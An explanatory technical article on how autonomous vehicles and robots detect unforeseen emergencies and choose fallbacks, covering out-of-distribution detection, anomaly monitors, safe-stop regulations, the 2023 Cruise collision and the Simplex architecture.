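# How Autonomous Agents Can Devise Emergency Responses to Situations They Were Not Trained For

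## Why an unforeseen emergency is a safety problem of its own

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a self-driving car, a delivery drone, a robot arm or a software assistant. Engineers now train many of these agents on data or in practice runs because nobody can write a rule for everything that happens on a busy street, but training has gaps too. An unforeseen situation is one that neither the agent's training nor its designers' rules covered. If the situation is dangerous, the agent has to act before anyone can retrain it. Research on emergency responses is about what the agent could do in the meantime.

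*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) describes a small-scale test of this problem in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car was assumed to have learned to drive by the rules of the road in a city without obstacles. It then approached an object in its lane at 20 or 30 kilometres per hour. Depending on the scenario, the object was a vending machine, a garbage container, a motorcycle, a cash machine, a street sign or a parked car. Without the emergency-response method, the car hit the object in every run, but the experimenters had scripted a worst case in which it kept following the road. A real learned driver might brake at the sight of a vending machine or swerve into a wall, and its training does not determine which.

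The same thing can happen away from roads. A worker might reach into the space where a camera-guided robot arm is moving, or a badly clamped workpiece might slip, shifting the seam that a welding robot is following.

### Basic terms

The trained policy is the rule the agent normally uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Engineers often train this policy by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions over many practice runs, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward.

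Suppose that the training examples come from a probability distribution P_train over pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as a camera image and y is the correct answer for it, such as "pedestrian". A distribution shift occurs when the examples met in use come from a different distribution, P_test. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, distinguish several forms:

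- In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. A drone whose vision model learned from daytime images flies at night.
- In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. A pedestrian detector goes to work in a country with more pedestrians.
- In concept shift, the process that generates the data changes. A drone's actuators wear out, and the same command no longer produces the same movement.

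Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ markedly from the data on which engineers trained the system. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition more precise than that. They add a second view, functional uncertainty, which concerns where a particular model gives reliable predictions. The two views can lead to different conclusions, since a model may fail on a rare input even when the distribution has not changed.

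Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that an out-of-distribution situation is not necessarily dangerous, because an agent can meet something new and handle it well. Their reference point is the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system and argued that it is safe. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside that domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign if only a few training images showed it. The safety argument covers only the domain, so nobody can promise that the car will be safe outside it, although it may be.

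A runtime monitor watches the agent during use and raises an alarm when the agent's normal behaviour may no longer be reliable. A fallback is any behaviour that replaces the trained policy after an alarm. A prepared fallback, such as stopping, is one that engineers design or train before deployment. An online response is a fallback that the agent works out during the emergency from what it observes.

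### The problem in two parts

Maguire and colleagues consider an agent that has lost nearly everything it normally relies on. Its trained policy is unreliable because neural networks give erratic outputs on inputs very unlike their training data. Its models of the environment may be wrong because they describe the old conditions. Regions that the designers marked as safe may no longer be safe. Retraining comes too late because it takes many encounters with the new danger, and the first may destroy the agent or kill someone.

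This is a worst case. A car in front of a vending machine still has working brakes, and its model of its own stopping distance is probably as good as it was before. It is therefore useful to ask which of these four supports any proposed emergency method relies on.

The task then has two parts, emergency detection and response generation. The detector uses the agent's observations and the policy's planned actions to predict whether an emergency is imminent. If one is, the response generator takes over the controls for a fixed number of time steps and replaces the policy's actions with a sequence devised for that situation. Otherwise, the policy stays in control. In the system of Maguire and colleagues, a trial-and-error search finds the sequence. A false alarm leads to a needless manoeuvre, while a late alarm leaves less time for the response. Even with a perfect detector, the agent would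 still need a way to choose what to do next. Maguire and colleagues found plenty of earlier work on noticing novelty, but described the best response to it as an open problem.

### The question in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes five research problems about accidents with machine learning, including robustness to distributional change. In this problem, engineers train a model on one distribution, p₀, and deploy it on another, p*, with plenty of labelled data for the first and little or none for the second. Amodei and colleagues want the model to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person.

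"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is most concerned that a system facing unfamiliar inputs will make errors with high confidence. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones and often assigns high confidence to its mistakes. An agent in charge of a power grid could likewise conclude, wrongly but confidently, that a region is short of power, and overload the grid. Safety checks that rely on learned systems have the same weakness. If a vision system must confirm that a route is clear, and something on the route differs enough from its training data, the check can fail without any outward sign.

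Amodei and colleagues briefly discuss what an agent should do after detection. The natural response is to ask people, but it may be unclear what to ask, and in a time-critical situation there may be no chance to ask. The agent could also follow a conservative policy. For instance, reachability analysis can keep a system in states from which a known cautious policy can always return it to safety, though they knew of no work that had combined this with a detector of OOD failures. Agents that can move and act have more options, such as going closer to a speaker in a noisy room or trying a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. They called the whole topic a "mostly unexplored challenge" for reinforcement learning.

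Most of those suggestions suit an agent with time to spare, but a car a second or two from a collision has little time to gather information. The field has also advanced since 2016. The review by Hodge and colleagues includes systems that select or compose a fallback while the robot is running, though only a handful among a very large number of detection techniques. That ratio is weak evidence of neglect, because a review of detection would mostly cover detection techniques anyway.

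### The whole system and not only the model

An image classifier can decline to label an unfamiliar picture, but Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitor detects that a learned component can't handle the situation reliably. Keeping the current course is also a choice with consequences. The researchers conclude that engineers have to design the monitor, the decision-making algorithm and the fallback together.

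The running example is a drone that delivers parcels in a city. Suppose its vision system misses two objects, an unfamiliar breed of bird far away and a tree close by. These are similar errors for the model, but only missing the tree is likely to cause a crash, so a monitor that only measures how unusual an image is will rank them badly. Now suppose the monitor works and the drone responds by landing. If its sensing is already poor, it may land on a busy road, in which case the fallback has created a hazard that did not exist before the alarm.

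Sinha and colleagues also separate three timescales, which are, from shortest to longest, the individual decision, the episode (one whole trip or task), and the data lifecycle, in which engineers collect records from operation and retrain. Conditions tend to persist within an episode. Training images come shuffled from many kinds of weather, but a car on a particular trip mostly drives through one kind, so its errors come in clusters. Several missed detections in a row may be dangerous even if a single one is tolerable. During an episode, the agent can also reduce its risk, for example by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres in regions where it has little data. An emergency falls within the first two timescales, so retraining can only help agents that meet the same situation later.

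They think provable safety is virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because designers generally cannot identify every feature of the environment that affects a learned component.

### Does the agent have to understand what it has met?

Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, approach the subject through open-world learning, the study of systems that keep meeting new kinds of things after deployment. Ordinary machine learning assumes that no new classes of object will appear, which is called the closed-world assumption. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption and define the handling of novelty as a pair (c, r), where c characterises the novelty in terms of what the agent already knows, and r is the response, a plan of action that the agent forms from c and revises as it observes more. For example, a car that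 can establish only that a strange object is moving and is on the road can wait for it to leave. If the object resembles a pig, the car can behave as it would for a pig. If the agent cannot characterise the novelty at all, it uses a default response, which for a car means slowing down as soon as it can.

Liu and colleagues say that an agent needs extensive prior knowledge to describe a novelty in any useful way. Maguire and colleagues, by contrast, count it as a strength that their method never identifies the obstacle, because this makes the method general. Characterising an obstacle takes time and can be wrong, but an agent that skips this step cannot distinguish a cardboard box from a child.

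### Why the usual remedies leave a gap

Engineers already have ways of making learned agents safer, and one might expect some combination of them to cover emergencies.

The first is to penalise dangerous behaviour during training. A common formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent looks for a policy π that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

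R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, C is a cost for unsafe behaviour, γ is a discount on later steps, and d is the most cost the designers will accept. Both expectations are averages over the training environment. A danger that never occurred there added nothing to the cost, so the agent learned nothing about it from the constraint. Averages are also poorly suited to disasters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a smooth penalty may be unable to represent a violation that is rare but catastrophic.

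Recent evidence suggests that constraints learned in this way generalize poorly. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms to advise simulated diabetes patients, across three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups. Policies that met the safety requirements on the training patients frequently broke them on new ones. A run-time filter corrected much of the problem by forecasting blood glucose after each candidate action and discouraging actions that would take it out of bounds. For the stronger algorithms, the filter raised the time that patients spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14 per cent. But its forecasts come from a learned model, which represents each new patient as a weighted mixture of patterns from earlier data. An unseen patient is a milder kind of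 novelty than a vending machine in the road, and it is not clear that the filter would still work for the stronger kind.

The second remedy restricts the agent to states or actions that the designers know to be safe. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter hard-coded to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. They write that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, but they doubt that anyone could list all the ways an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail. Recovery policies learned from examples of danger cover more failures, but they have the same problem because someone still has to supply the examples.

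Continual learning, the third remedy, lets the agent keep learning after deployment. It addresses novelty directly and may well be the right long-term answer, but the agent needs repeated encounters and a lot of time to learn. Kwon and colleagues note that the agent can break safety constraints while it adapts. Liu and colleagues, who advocate learning on the job, call reinforcement learning by a car in traffic very dangerous.

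### Checking against fit

Engineers can check a prepared fallback before anyone depends on it. For example, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a fixed rule that checks candidate actions before each movement, using an exact description of the robot's joints, outline and braking, and rejects any that would break a constraint. If no candidate is left, the robot tries a series of fallbacks in order: it stops, backs up to the last state that offered an acceptable action, plans again with more candidates, or calls for a human operator. In this design, engineers verify the stopping manoeuvre offline for every state in the robot's operating envelope, so that it is always available.

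That promise depends on a cautious description and on sensors that identify free space correctly, to their specified confidence. It does not cover unmodelled payloads, blind spots or obstacles that bend, and Zhong and colleagues state that their result does not certify physical safety. They also want engineers to report how often the robot resorts to the ladder, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful.

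*Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that every autonomous system eventually meets conditions outside those in which its designers validated it. It therefore recommends that designers decide beforehand which signals should narrow the system's permitted actions, which should switch it to a conservative policy, and which should require a person's authorisation.

A prepared behaviour can work exactly as the engineers verified and still be wrong for the emergency. For example, a verified stop is fine on a warehouse floor, but on a railway crossing it leaves the passengers in front of a train.

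An online response can fit the situation better because it depends on current sensor readings. In simulated runs by Maguire and colleagues, the car sometimes changed lanes to go round the obstacle, though they note that in other situations it may only be able to brake as hard as possible. But no engineer examines the chosen sequence of actions before the car carries it out, and only a second or two of observations support it. Engineers can test the procedure that generates responses by running it through many staged emergencies. The resulting success rate covers only the emergencies they thought to stage, so they must judge how far it extends to one that nobody imagined.

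Some designs combine the two. When Zhong and colleagues' robot replans, it produces an online response, and the fixed rule still screens every action the planner proposes. This protects well against a bad proposal from the planner, but much less against a hazard missing from the description on which the rule depends.

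## Detecting the emergency early enough to act

An agent cannot begin a prepared fallback or an online response until its runtime monitor raises an alarm, so a late alarm leaves less time to act. Some monitors measure how unusual the current observation is and treat novelty as a warning. Others estimate whether the task has failed, or whether the robot can still recover. Monitors that rely on novelty can miss dangers that look ordinary and raise false alarms, since unusual observations are often harmless.

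### Novelty as a badly redrawn image

Maguire and colleagues measure novelty with a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses the camera image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. Since the list is too short to hold every pixel, the network relies on features its training images have in common, such as road surfaces and building fronts. It therefore tends to redraw an object badly if nothing like it appeared in training.

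"Variational" means that the encoder describes an image by the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the decoder redraws the image from a random sample of that distribution. Training reduces both the difference between the original and redrawn images and the divergence of the encoder's distribution from a standard normal distribution. Because the sampling is random, the quality of the redrawn image varies a little even when the scene does not change.

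The training images came from one hour of simulated driving around the CARLA city without obstacles. At 20 frames per second, this produced 72,000 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the network went through the whole set 182 times.

The reconstruction error at time t is the mean squared difference between the two images:

eₜ = (1/P) Σₖ (Iₜ,ₖ − Ĩₜ,ₖ)²

Here Iₜ,ₖ is the k-th pixel value in the camera image, Ĩₜ,ₖ is the corresponding value in the redrawn image, and P is the number of values in each image. Each pixel has separate red, green and blue values, so P is 64 × 64 × 3, or 12,288.

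Averaging the error over the whole image makes distant objects hard to detect. Suppose the normal error is about 26 and the alarm threshold is 35, which is close to the values on one of the test roads. If we also assume, for illustration, that the network redraws an object with an average squared error of 900, the object has to fill about 1 per cent of the image before the mean reaches the threshold. The object may be visible to the camera well before that.

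### The alarm rule

To gain time, Maguire and colleagues forecast the error instead of waiting for it to cross the threshold. At every time step, their rule works as follows:

1. Take the last 15 reconstruction errors, which cover 0.75 seconds.
2. Fit a second-order polynomial to them, a curve of the form a + bt + ct², which can follow a rise that is speeding up.
3. Extend the curve 7 steps, or 0.35 seconds, into the future.
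4. Raise the alarm if the last 3 of those predicted errors all exceed the threshold.

The last three predictions lie 5, 6 and 7 steps ahead, so a correct forecast gives a warning roughly a quarter of a second before the actual error crosses the threshold. A car at 20 kilometres per hour covers about 1.4 metres in that time. Extrapolating further would give earlier warnings, but the predictions would be less certain. Designers can compensate by requiring more predicted errors above the threshold, but this loses some of the extra warning time.

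Maguire and colleagues set the threshold by hand for each scenario after looking at the normal range of errors there, and the values ran from 29 to 38. For example, they recorded the errors on one stretch of road with no obstacle and fitted a probability distribution to them. According to the fitted curve, 99.5 per cent of normal errors on that road lie below 35.65, and the experiments there used a threshold of 35.

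Calibrating the detector did not require the obstacles, but it was done on the stretch of road where each one would appear. A car in a real city would need either a threshold for every street or a single one for all of them. A single threshold would probably cause needless alarms on streets that the network redraws poorly and late alarms on streets that it redraws well.

A 99.5 per cent limit is also less strict than it sounds, because at 20 frames per second the remaining 0.5 per cent is 360 frames per hour of normal driving. Requiring three high predictions in a row should filter out many of these, although neighbouring frames are similar and their errors may rise together. Maguire and colleagues report how often the car avoided the obstacle but not the false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the system would take control on an empty road.

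### How much time the alarm leaves

On average, the alarm came when the car was about 8 metres from the obstacle. At 20 kilometres per hour, or 5.6 metres per second, a car that kept its speed would hit the obstacle in about 1.4 seconds (calculated from the reported figures). The emergency response lasted 30 time steps, or 1.5 seconds, so it had to slow or turn the car well before its last step. The researchers attribute some collisions to late detection and think the same manoeuvres might have worked with more distance.

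Whether 1.4 seconds is enough depends on the response. Suppose the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a reasonable figure for a dry road. From 20 kilometres per hour, the car would stop in about 2.2 metres, so braking fully at the alarm would leave plenty of room. A method that has to try out different actions first would use up some of that room. From 50 kilometres per hour, the braking distance is nearly 14 metres, so an alarm at 8 metres would be too late even for full braking. The experiments at 30 kilometres per hour don't show how the alarm distance changes with speed, because the researchers switched the detector off and triggered the response by hand.

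### Comparing meanings instead of pixels

Reconstruction error depends on how a scene looks, so it can miss hazards that depend on what the scene contains. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an air taxi that has located its landing pad with high confidence while the building underneath is on fire. The paper's system, AESOP, uses a fast anomaly detector to compare the current scene with a stored record of normal operation, and a slower language model to judge whether an anomaly matters.

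The comparison uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text or images. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Before deployment, engineers collect observations made while the robot was working safely. An object detector lists the objects in each image in words, and a template adds a description of the robot and its task. A language model then turns this text into an embedding eᵢ, which the engineers store.

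During operation, the same steps produce an embedding eₜ for the current scene. The simplest anomaly score is

s(eₜ) = −maxᵢ [ eᵢ · eₜ / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eₜ‖) ]

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Taking the maximum selects the most similar past experience. A score of −1 therefore means a perfect match, and higher scores mean a more unusual scene. For their main results, Sinha and colleagues used the five closest stored embeddings instead of one, which generally worked better when the store was small.

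To set the threshold τ, engineers score each stored embedding against all the others, but not against itself, since it would always match perfectly. They then set τ to the smallest value that is at least as high as a chosen share α of these scores. The experiments used α = 0.95, so about 5 per cent of normal scenes trigger the alarm by design.

Sinha and colleagues state that the detector runs at 20 hertz (20 times per second) on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a drone, though their detailed timings show 18.8 hertz for the object detector together with MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters. GPT-4, which they queried over the internet and prompted to reason step by step, took almost 19 seconds per answer. Mistral, a language model about 64 times as large as MPNet, was much better at recognising anomalies in complicated scenes but took 0.32 seconds per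 embedding.

The difference appeared in tests on CARLA driving images. The anomalies were a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, both based on real failures of self-driving perception systems. CLIP, a model that relates images to text, computed embeddings directly from the camera image. The comparison was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

| Detector | Anomalies detected | Normal scenes wrongly flagged |
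|---|---:|---:|
| MPNet, from text | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral, from text | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP, from images | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |
| Mistral, routes missing from the store | 96% | 19% |
| CLIP, routes missing from the store | 99% | 57% |

The MPNet and Mistral results depend on a correct list of objects. The simulated images confused the object detector, so Sinha and colleagues corrected its mistakes before computing the embeddings. Without the corrections, even Mistral reached a mean accuracy of only about 70 per cent. Sinha and colleagues argue that object detection would be more reliable on real images, which is plausible for common objects but optimistic for the unexpected ones that the monitor is meant to catch.

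### Estimating failure directly

A monitor can also estimate whether something has gone wrong without first measuring novelty. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for robots that handle objects. The system uses recent camera images and the written task instruction to estimate the current phase of the task, the probability of failure and the probability that the task is complete.

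The researchers first trained the network on 25 hours of robot recordings without failure labels. Among other training tasks, it predicted features of future images from the current images and the robot's state and commands. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of episodes with labelled phases and failures.

In 40 trials in which a real two-armed robot packed reels into a container, RoboMonitor detected 15 of the 18 failures and triggered no needless recoveries. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, it detected 11 of 12 failures, again with no false triggers. These samples are small. At 95 per cent confidence, the real-robot results are compatible with a true detection rate of about 59 to 96 per cent and with false triggers in up to about 7 per cent of trials.

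Ajith and colleagues also ran a harder test on recorded episodes, mixing normal runs with failed ones and varying the robot's timing. They measured average precision, which is 100 per cent when a detector ranks every real failure above every normal moment. RoboMonitor scored 46 per cent after training on 52 labelled episodes and 72 per cent after training on 100. A competing model, Robometer, scored 59 per cent with 52 episodes.

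RoboMonitor recognises failures during execution but does not forecast them. Each estimate takes 180 to 200 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. This delay is acceptable when a robot drops a reel, because it can pick the reel up again, but a car at 20 kilometres per hour travels about a metre in that time, and detecting a crash after it has happened is of little use. The researchers also trained the monitor on labelled examples of the same tasks they tested it on, so the results do not show how well it would recognise a kind of failure that nobody had labelled.

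### Predicting when recovery will become impossible

A walking robot can reach a state from which it is bound to fall while it is still off the ground. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, try to raise the alarm before that point. Their monitor estimates whether a particular balancing controller could bring a Unitree G1 humanoid back to a stable standing position within 3 seconds. The quantity it learns is

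V(x) = E[ min g(xₖ), for k = 0, …, 150 ], starting from x₀ = x.

The function g measures how far the robot is from standing upright and still, and is zero or negative once the robot is there. The minimum is the closest the robot comes to that condition over 150 steps of 0.02 seconds, with the balancing controller running throughout. The expectation E averages over sensor noise and variations in properties such as friction and body mass. A low V means recovery is likely.

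Learning V requires many examples of near-falls, which ordinary practice rarely provides. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a second controller to drive the simulated robot into states where the monitor's predictions were uncertain, while avoiding those it already classed as unrecoverable. The balancing controller then tried to recover from each new state, and the outcomes became training data. Over 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states that the monitor correctly identified rose from 67 to 89 per cent in a test with strong, unfamiliar pushes.

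Some states remain unfamiliar even after this training, and the monitor treats them as unrecoverable because its prediction of recovery may be unreliable there. It switches to the balancing controller if V rises above −0.2 or if its measure of uncertainty rises above 0.2.

The researchers tested the monitor in simulation by pushing the robot's pelvis, torso or foot as it walked, with 4,096 trials for each range of push durations. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or under the gentlest pushes. Under the most severe pushes, which lasted up to 0.3 seconds, it predicted failure with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground.

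The 0.58 seconds is measured from when V reaches 0.9, far above the −0.2 at which the balancing controller takes over. By then, recovery has probably failed, and Feng and colleagues suggest using the remaining time to limit the damage from the fall. They demonstrate the monitor on the physical robot but report no lead times or failure rates for it.

They also report that the monitor predicted every eventual fall in the tests with the normal walking controller. But an early alarm helps only to the extent that the fallback controller can use the extra time. Under the most severe pushes, switching to the balancing controller only reduced falls from 12.2 to 8.9 per cent of trials. The researchers attribute most of the remaining falls to the harsh noise and random variation in the simulation, and they expect fewer on a real robot.

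### Why novel does not mean dangerous

Maguire and colleagues' alarm rule does not check whether the car is heading towards the unfamiliar object. A vending machine on the pavement could raise the reconstruction error much as one in the lane would. The researchers placed every obstacle in the car's path, so the unfamiliar objects in their tests were always dangerous.

Sinha and colleagues show that a scene can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. In an experiment with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector because the drone had not seen one before, although it posed no threat to the landing. The language model then correctly let the landing go ahead. The same problem appeared on a larger scale when the researchers removed certain routes from the stored experience. CLIP then flagged 57 per cent of normal scenes on those routes, up from 5 per cent, because the roads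 looked different from the remaining stored scenes, although they were no more dangerous than before. Sinha and colleagues describe the text-based approach as unaffected by visual appearance, yet Mistral's false alarms also rose, from 5 to 19 per cent.

Dangers that look familiar are a more serious problem, because they produce no alarm. In the air-taxi tests, a swarming flock of birds counted as an anomaly and a single flying bird as normal, but their descriptions are so similar that the detector could confuse them. Telling them apart became easier when the stored experience also covered other flying objects, such as blimps and small drones. The billboard stop sign is also hard to detect, because stop signs and billboards are both ordinary sights and only the combination is misleading. Pixel-based detectors can miss familiar-looking dangers too, since a solid grey block on a grey road may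 add little reconstruction error.

A model can also fail on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues note that engineers may choose the training settings with the best overall score and get a model that never learned one particular traffic sign. An image of that sign may not be unusual enough to trigger a separate novelty detector, so the car could misread the sign without any alarm.

The best argument for estimating failure or recoverability directly is that robots also fail in familiar conditions. A robot can drop a familiar object in a familiar room or start to tip over on an ordinary floor. But monitors that do this depend on someone having defined failure beforehand. For a balancing robot, failure can be defined as not being upright and still. No comparably simple definition covers everything that could go wrong on a city street, where novelty may be the only warning available.

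### The cost of false and late alarms

A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangers or delays the warning. In the air-taxi tests, Sinha and colleagues raised the threshold from the 75th to the 95th percentile of normal scores, and MPNet's accuracy rose from 83 to 93 per cent. Accuracy on a test set can be misleading, though, because anomalies are far rarer in operation than in the test set. If one scene in 10,000 were anomalous, a detector that caught 95 per cent of anomalies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal scenes would produce more than 500 false alarms for every true one.

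Such a detector would raise too many false alarms to start an emergency manoeuvre each time. AESOP can tolerate many of them because an alarm only starts a check by the slower language model, while the drone keeps its escape routes open. The drone usually slows down during the check, so false alarms still delay it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from the anomalies that the language model classifies as harmless and avoid checking the same object twice.

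In Maguire and colleagues' system, by contrast, an alarm immediately takes control from the normal driver for 1.5 seconds. A false alarm could therefore cause a needless swerve or hard stop, and a collision with other traffic. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, warns that even an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load. It adds that an early mistake in a long task may show only after physical contact, or once few ways to recover remain. Waiting for certainty can therefore be as harmful as reacting to a false alarm.

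The humanoid experiments measured this trade-off. Under the most severe pushes, the monitor intervened in 20.2 per cent of trials, while 12.2 per cent of trials without the monitor ended in a fall. If the two sets of trials are comparable, about two in five interventions were unnecessary. This seems acceptable when the intervention only interrupts a walk. Feng and colleagues also tested a walking controller degraded by sensor noise and blackouts. Without any pushes, the monitor reduced this controller's falls from 35 to 11 per cent, but it intervened in 93 per cent of trials. That could protect an expensive robot during development, but a robot interrupted that often would get little work done.

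A simple calculation shows how the right threshold depends on the fallback. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that the fallback would prevent if it is, and F the harm that it would cause if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)F.

Suppose a needless response does harm F, a needed one prevents harm H, and p is the probability of an emergency. If F is a thousandth of H, it makes sense to act once p exceeds about one in a thousand. But H shrinks while the monitor collects more evidence, because a later response prevents less harm. Easing off the accelerator has a small F, so a car can do it on weak evidence and gain time for a better decision. A swerve needs much stronger evidence because it can cause a crash.

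## Fallbacks prepared in advance: stopping, backup controllers and trained recovery

The simplest prepared fallback after an alarm is to stop. Engineers can measure a car's braking distance long before an emergency, and once the car has stopped it can't run into anything. The safety of the stop also depends on where the car comes to rest, because other drivers may hit it.

### What the rules mean by a safe stop

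When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, the usual target is a minimal risk condition. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE J3016, 2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines this as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. At Level 3 of SAE's scale of automation, the system may ask a person in the vehicle to take over, and that person may then have to stop the car. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without help.

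Under J3016, the manoeuvre depends on what has failed. The car might brake in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive back to its depot. "Minimal" is therefore relative to the options the car still has. If it can no longer steer, its safest option may be to stop in traffic.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems with a driver on board. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It aims to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 60 kilometres per hour, stopping this way takes at least 4.2 seconds and 35 metres (calculated). This is sensible when the driver has fallen asleep, but much too slow when an object suddenly appears ahead. For imminent collisions, the regulation has a separate emergency manoeuvre that allows harder braking.

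The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a broader regulation for fully driverless vehicles, draft Regulation No. 185, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. NHTSA (2026), the United States road-safety regulator, has asked for public comment on a parallel draft.

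GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, describes a regulation that relies less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and its monitoring of cars in service. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must have their safety management audited and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. This approach suits unforeseen situations because nobody can stage them on a test track, but it depends heavily on the manufacturer's own argument and the people who audit it.

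GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May 2026 amendment to the new regulation that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach this condition when it needed to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April 2026, points out that the draft did not require them to report a car that stopped in an unsafe place, or one that came into conflict with other road users on the way there. Manufacturers would probably have to report a crash with injuries under other rules, but the regulator might never learn of a near miss during a fallback.

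### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

The most serious known failure of this kind happened while a car was moving to a better stopping place. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA that November, its car steered slightly right and braked hard but still hit her. The software detected a collision and stopped the car, which then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

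The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for the boards of Cruise and General Motors. Its report, published in January 2024, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. During the pull-over, the car reached about 12 kilometres per hour. A wide-angle camera on the left side of the car captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while the car was stationary, but did not classify or track them.

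According to the recall report, the car chose its response because its collision detection subsystem classified the impact as a side impact, for which the prepared response was to pull out of traffic. The car's fallbacks already included the correct response, which was to stay where it was. Cruise also had a good reason to include the pull-over, because a damaged car standing in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

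Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed the collision subsystem. It said a car with the update would have remained stationary in the same situation. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a company could test its cars for years without discovering the fault.

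The update corrected one misclassification, but the car still had to choose its fallback with the same sensors and software that had just misclassified the crash. It would be safer for the car to stay put after any collision unless it has positive evidence that nobody is under or beside it. This rule would block more lanes, and even whole streets if many cars stopped at once, as Waymo's did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. But after a collision, blocking a lane usually does much less harm than driving over someone.

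### Handing control to a simpler controller

Stopping ends the task, whereas the Simplex architecture is meant to keep the system running. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) explains that engineers pair a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that they can verify, and a switch selects which one is in control. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose designers backed up a sophisticated new flight controller with a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

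For a system that a linear model describes well, the method works as follows:

1. Engineers write the model as ẋ = Ax + Bu. The vector x describes the state, such as angles and speeds measured from a safe resting point, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the command.
2. They design a simple controller, u = Kx, so the system under its control follows ẋ = (A + BK)x.
3. They look for a positive definite matrix P that makes (A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) negative definite, and choose it so that the region xᵀPx ≤ 1 is as large as possible without crossing any safety limit.
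4. During operation, the switch checks whether the complex controller's next command would take the state out of that region. If it would, the simple controller takes over before this happens.

To prove this, let V(x) = xᵀPx. Under the simple controller, the rate of change of V is xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)]x, which step 3 makes negative everywhere except at the resting point. V therefore keeps falling, and a state that starts inside the region cannot leave it. The proof does not depend on the complex controller, so the guarantee holds even if that controller is a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the switch acts in time.

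But the proof assumes that A and B describe the real system, that the sensors measure x correctly, that the actuators deliver the command, and that the safety limits include every hazard that matters. An unforeseen situation can make any of these assumptions false.

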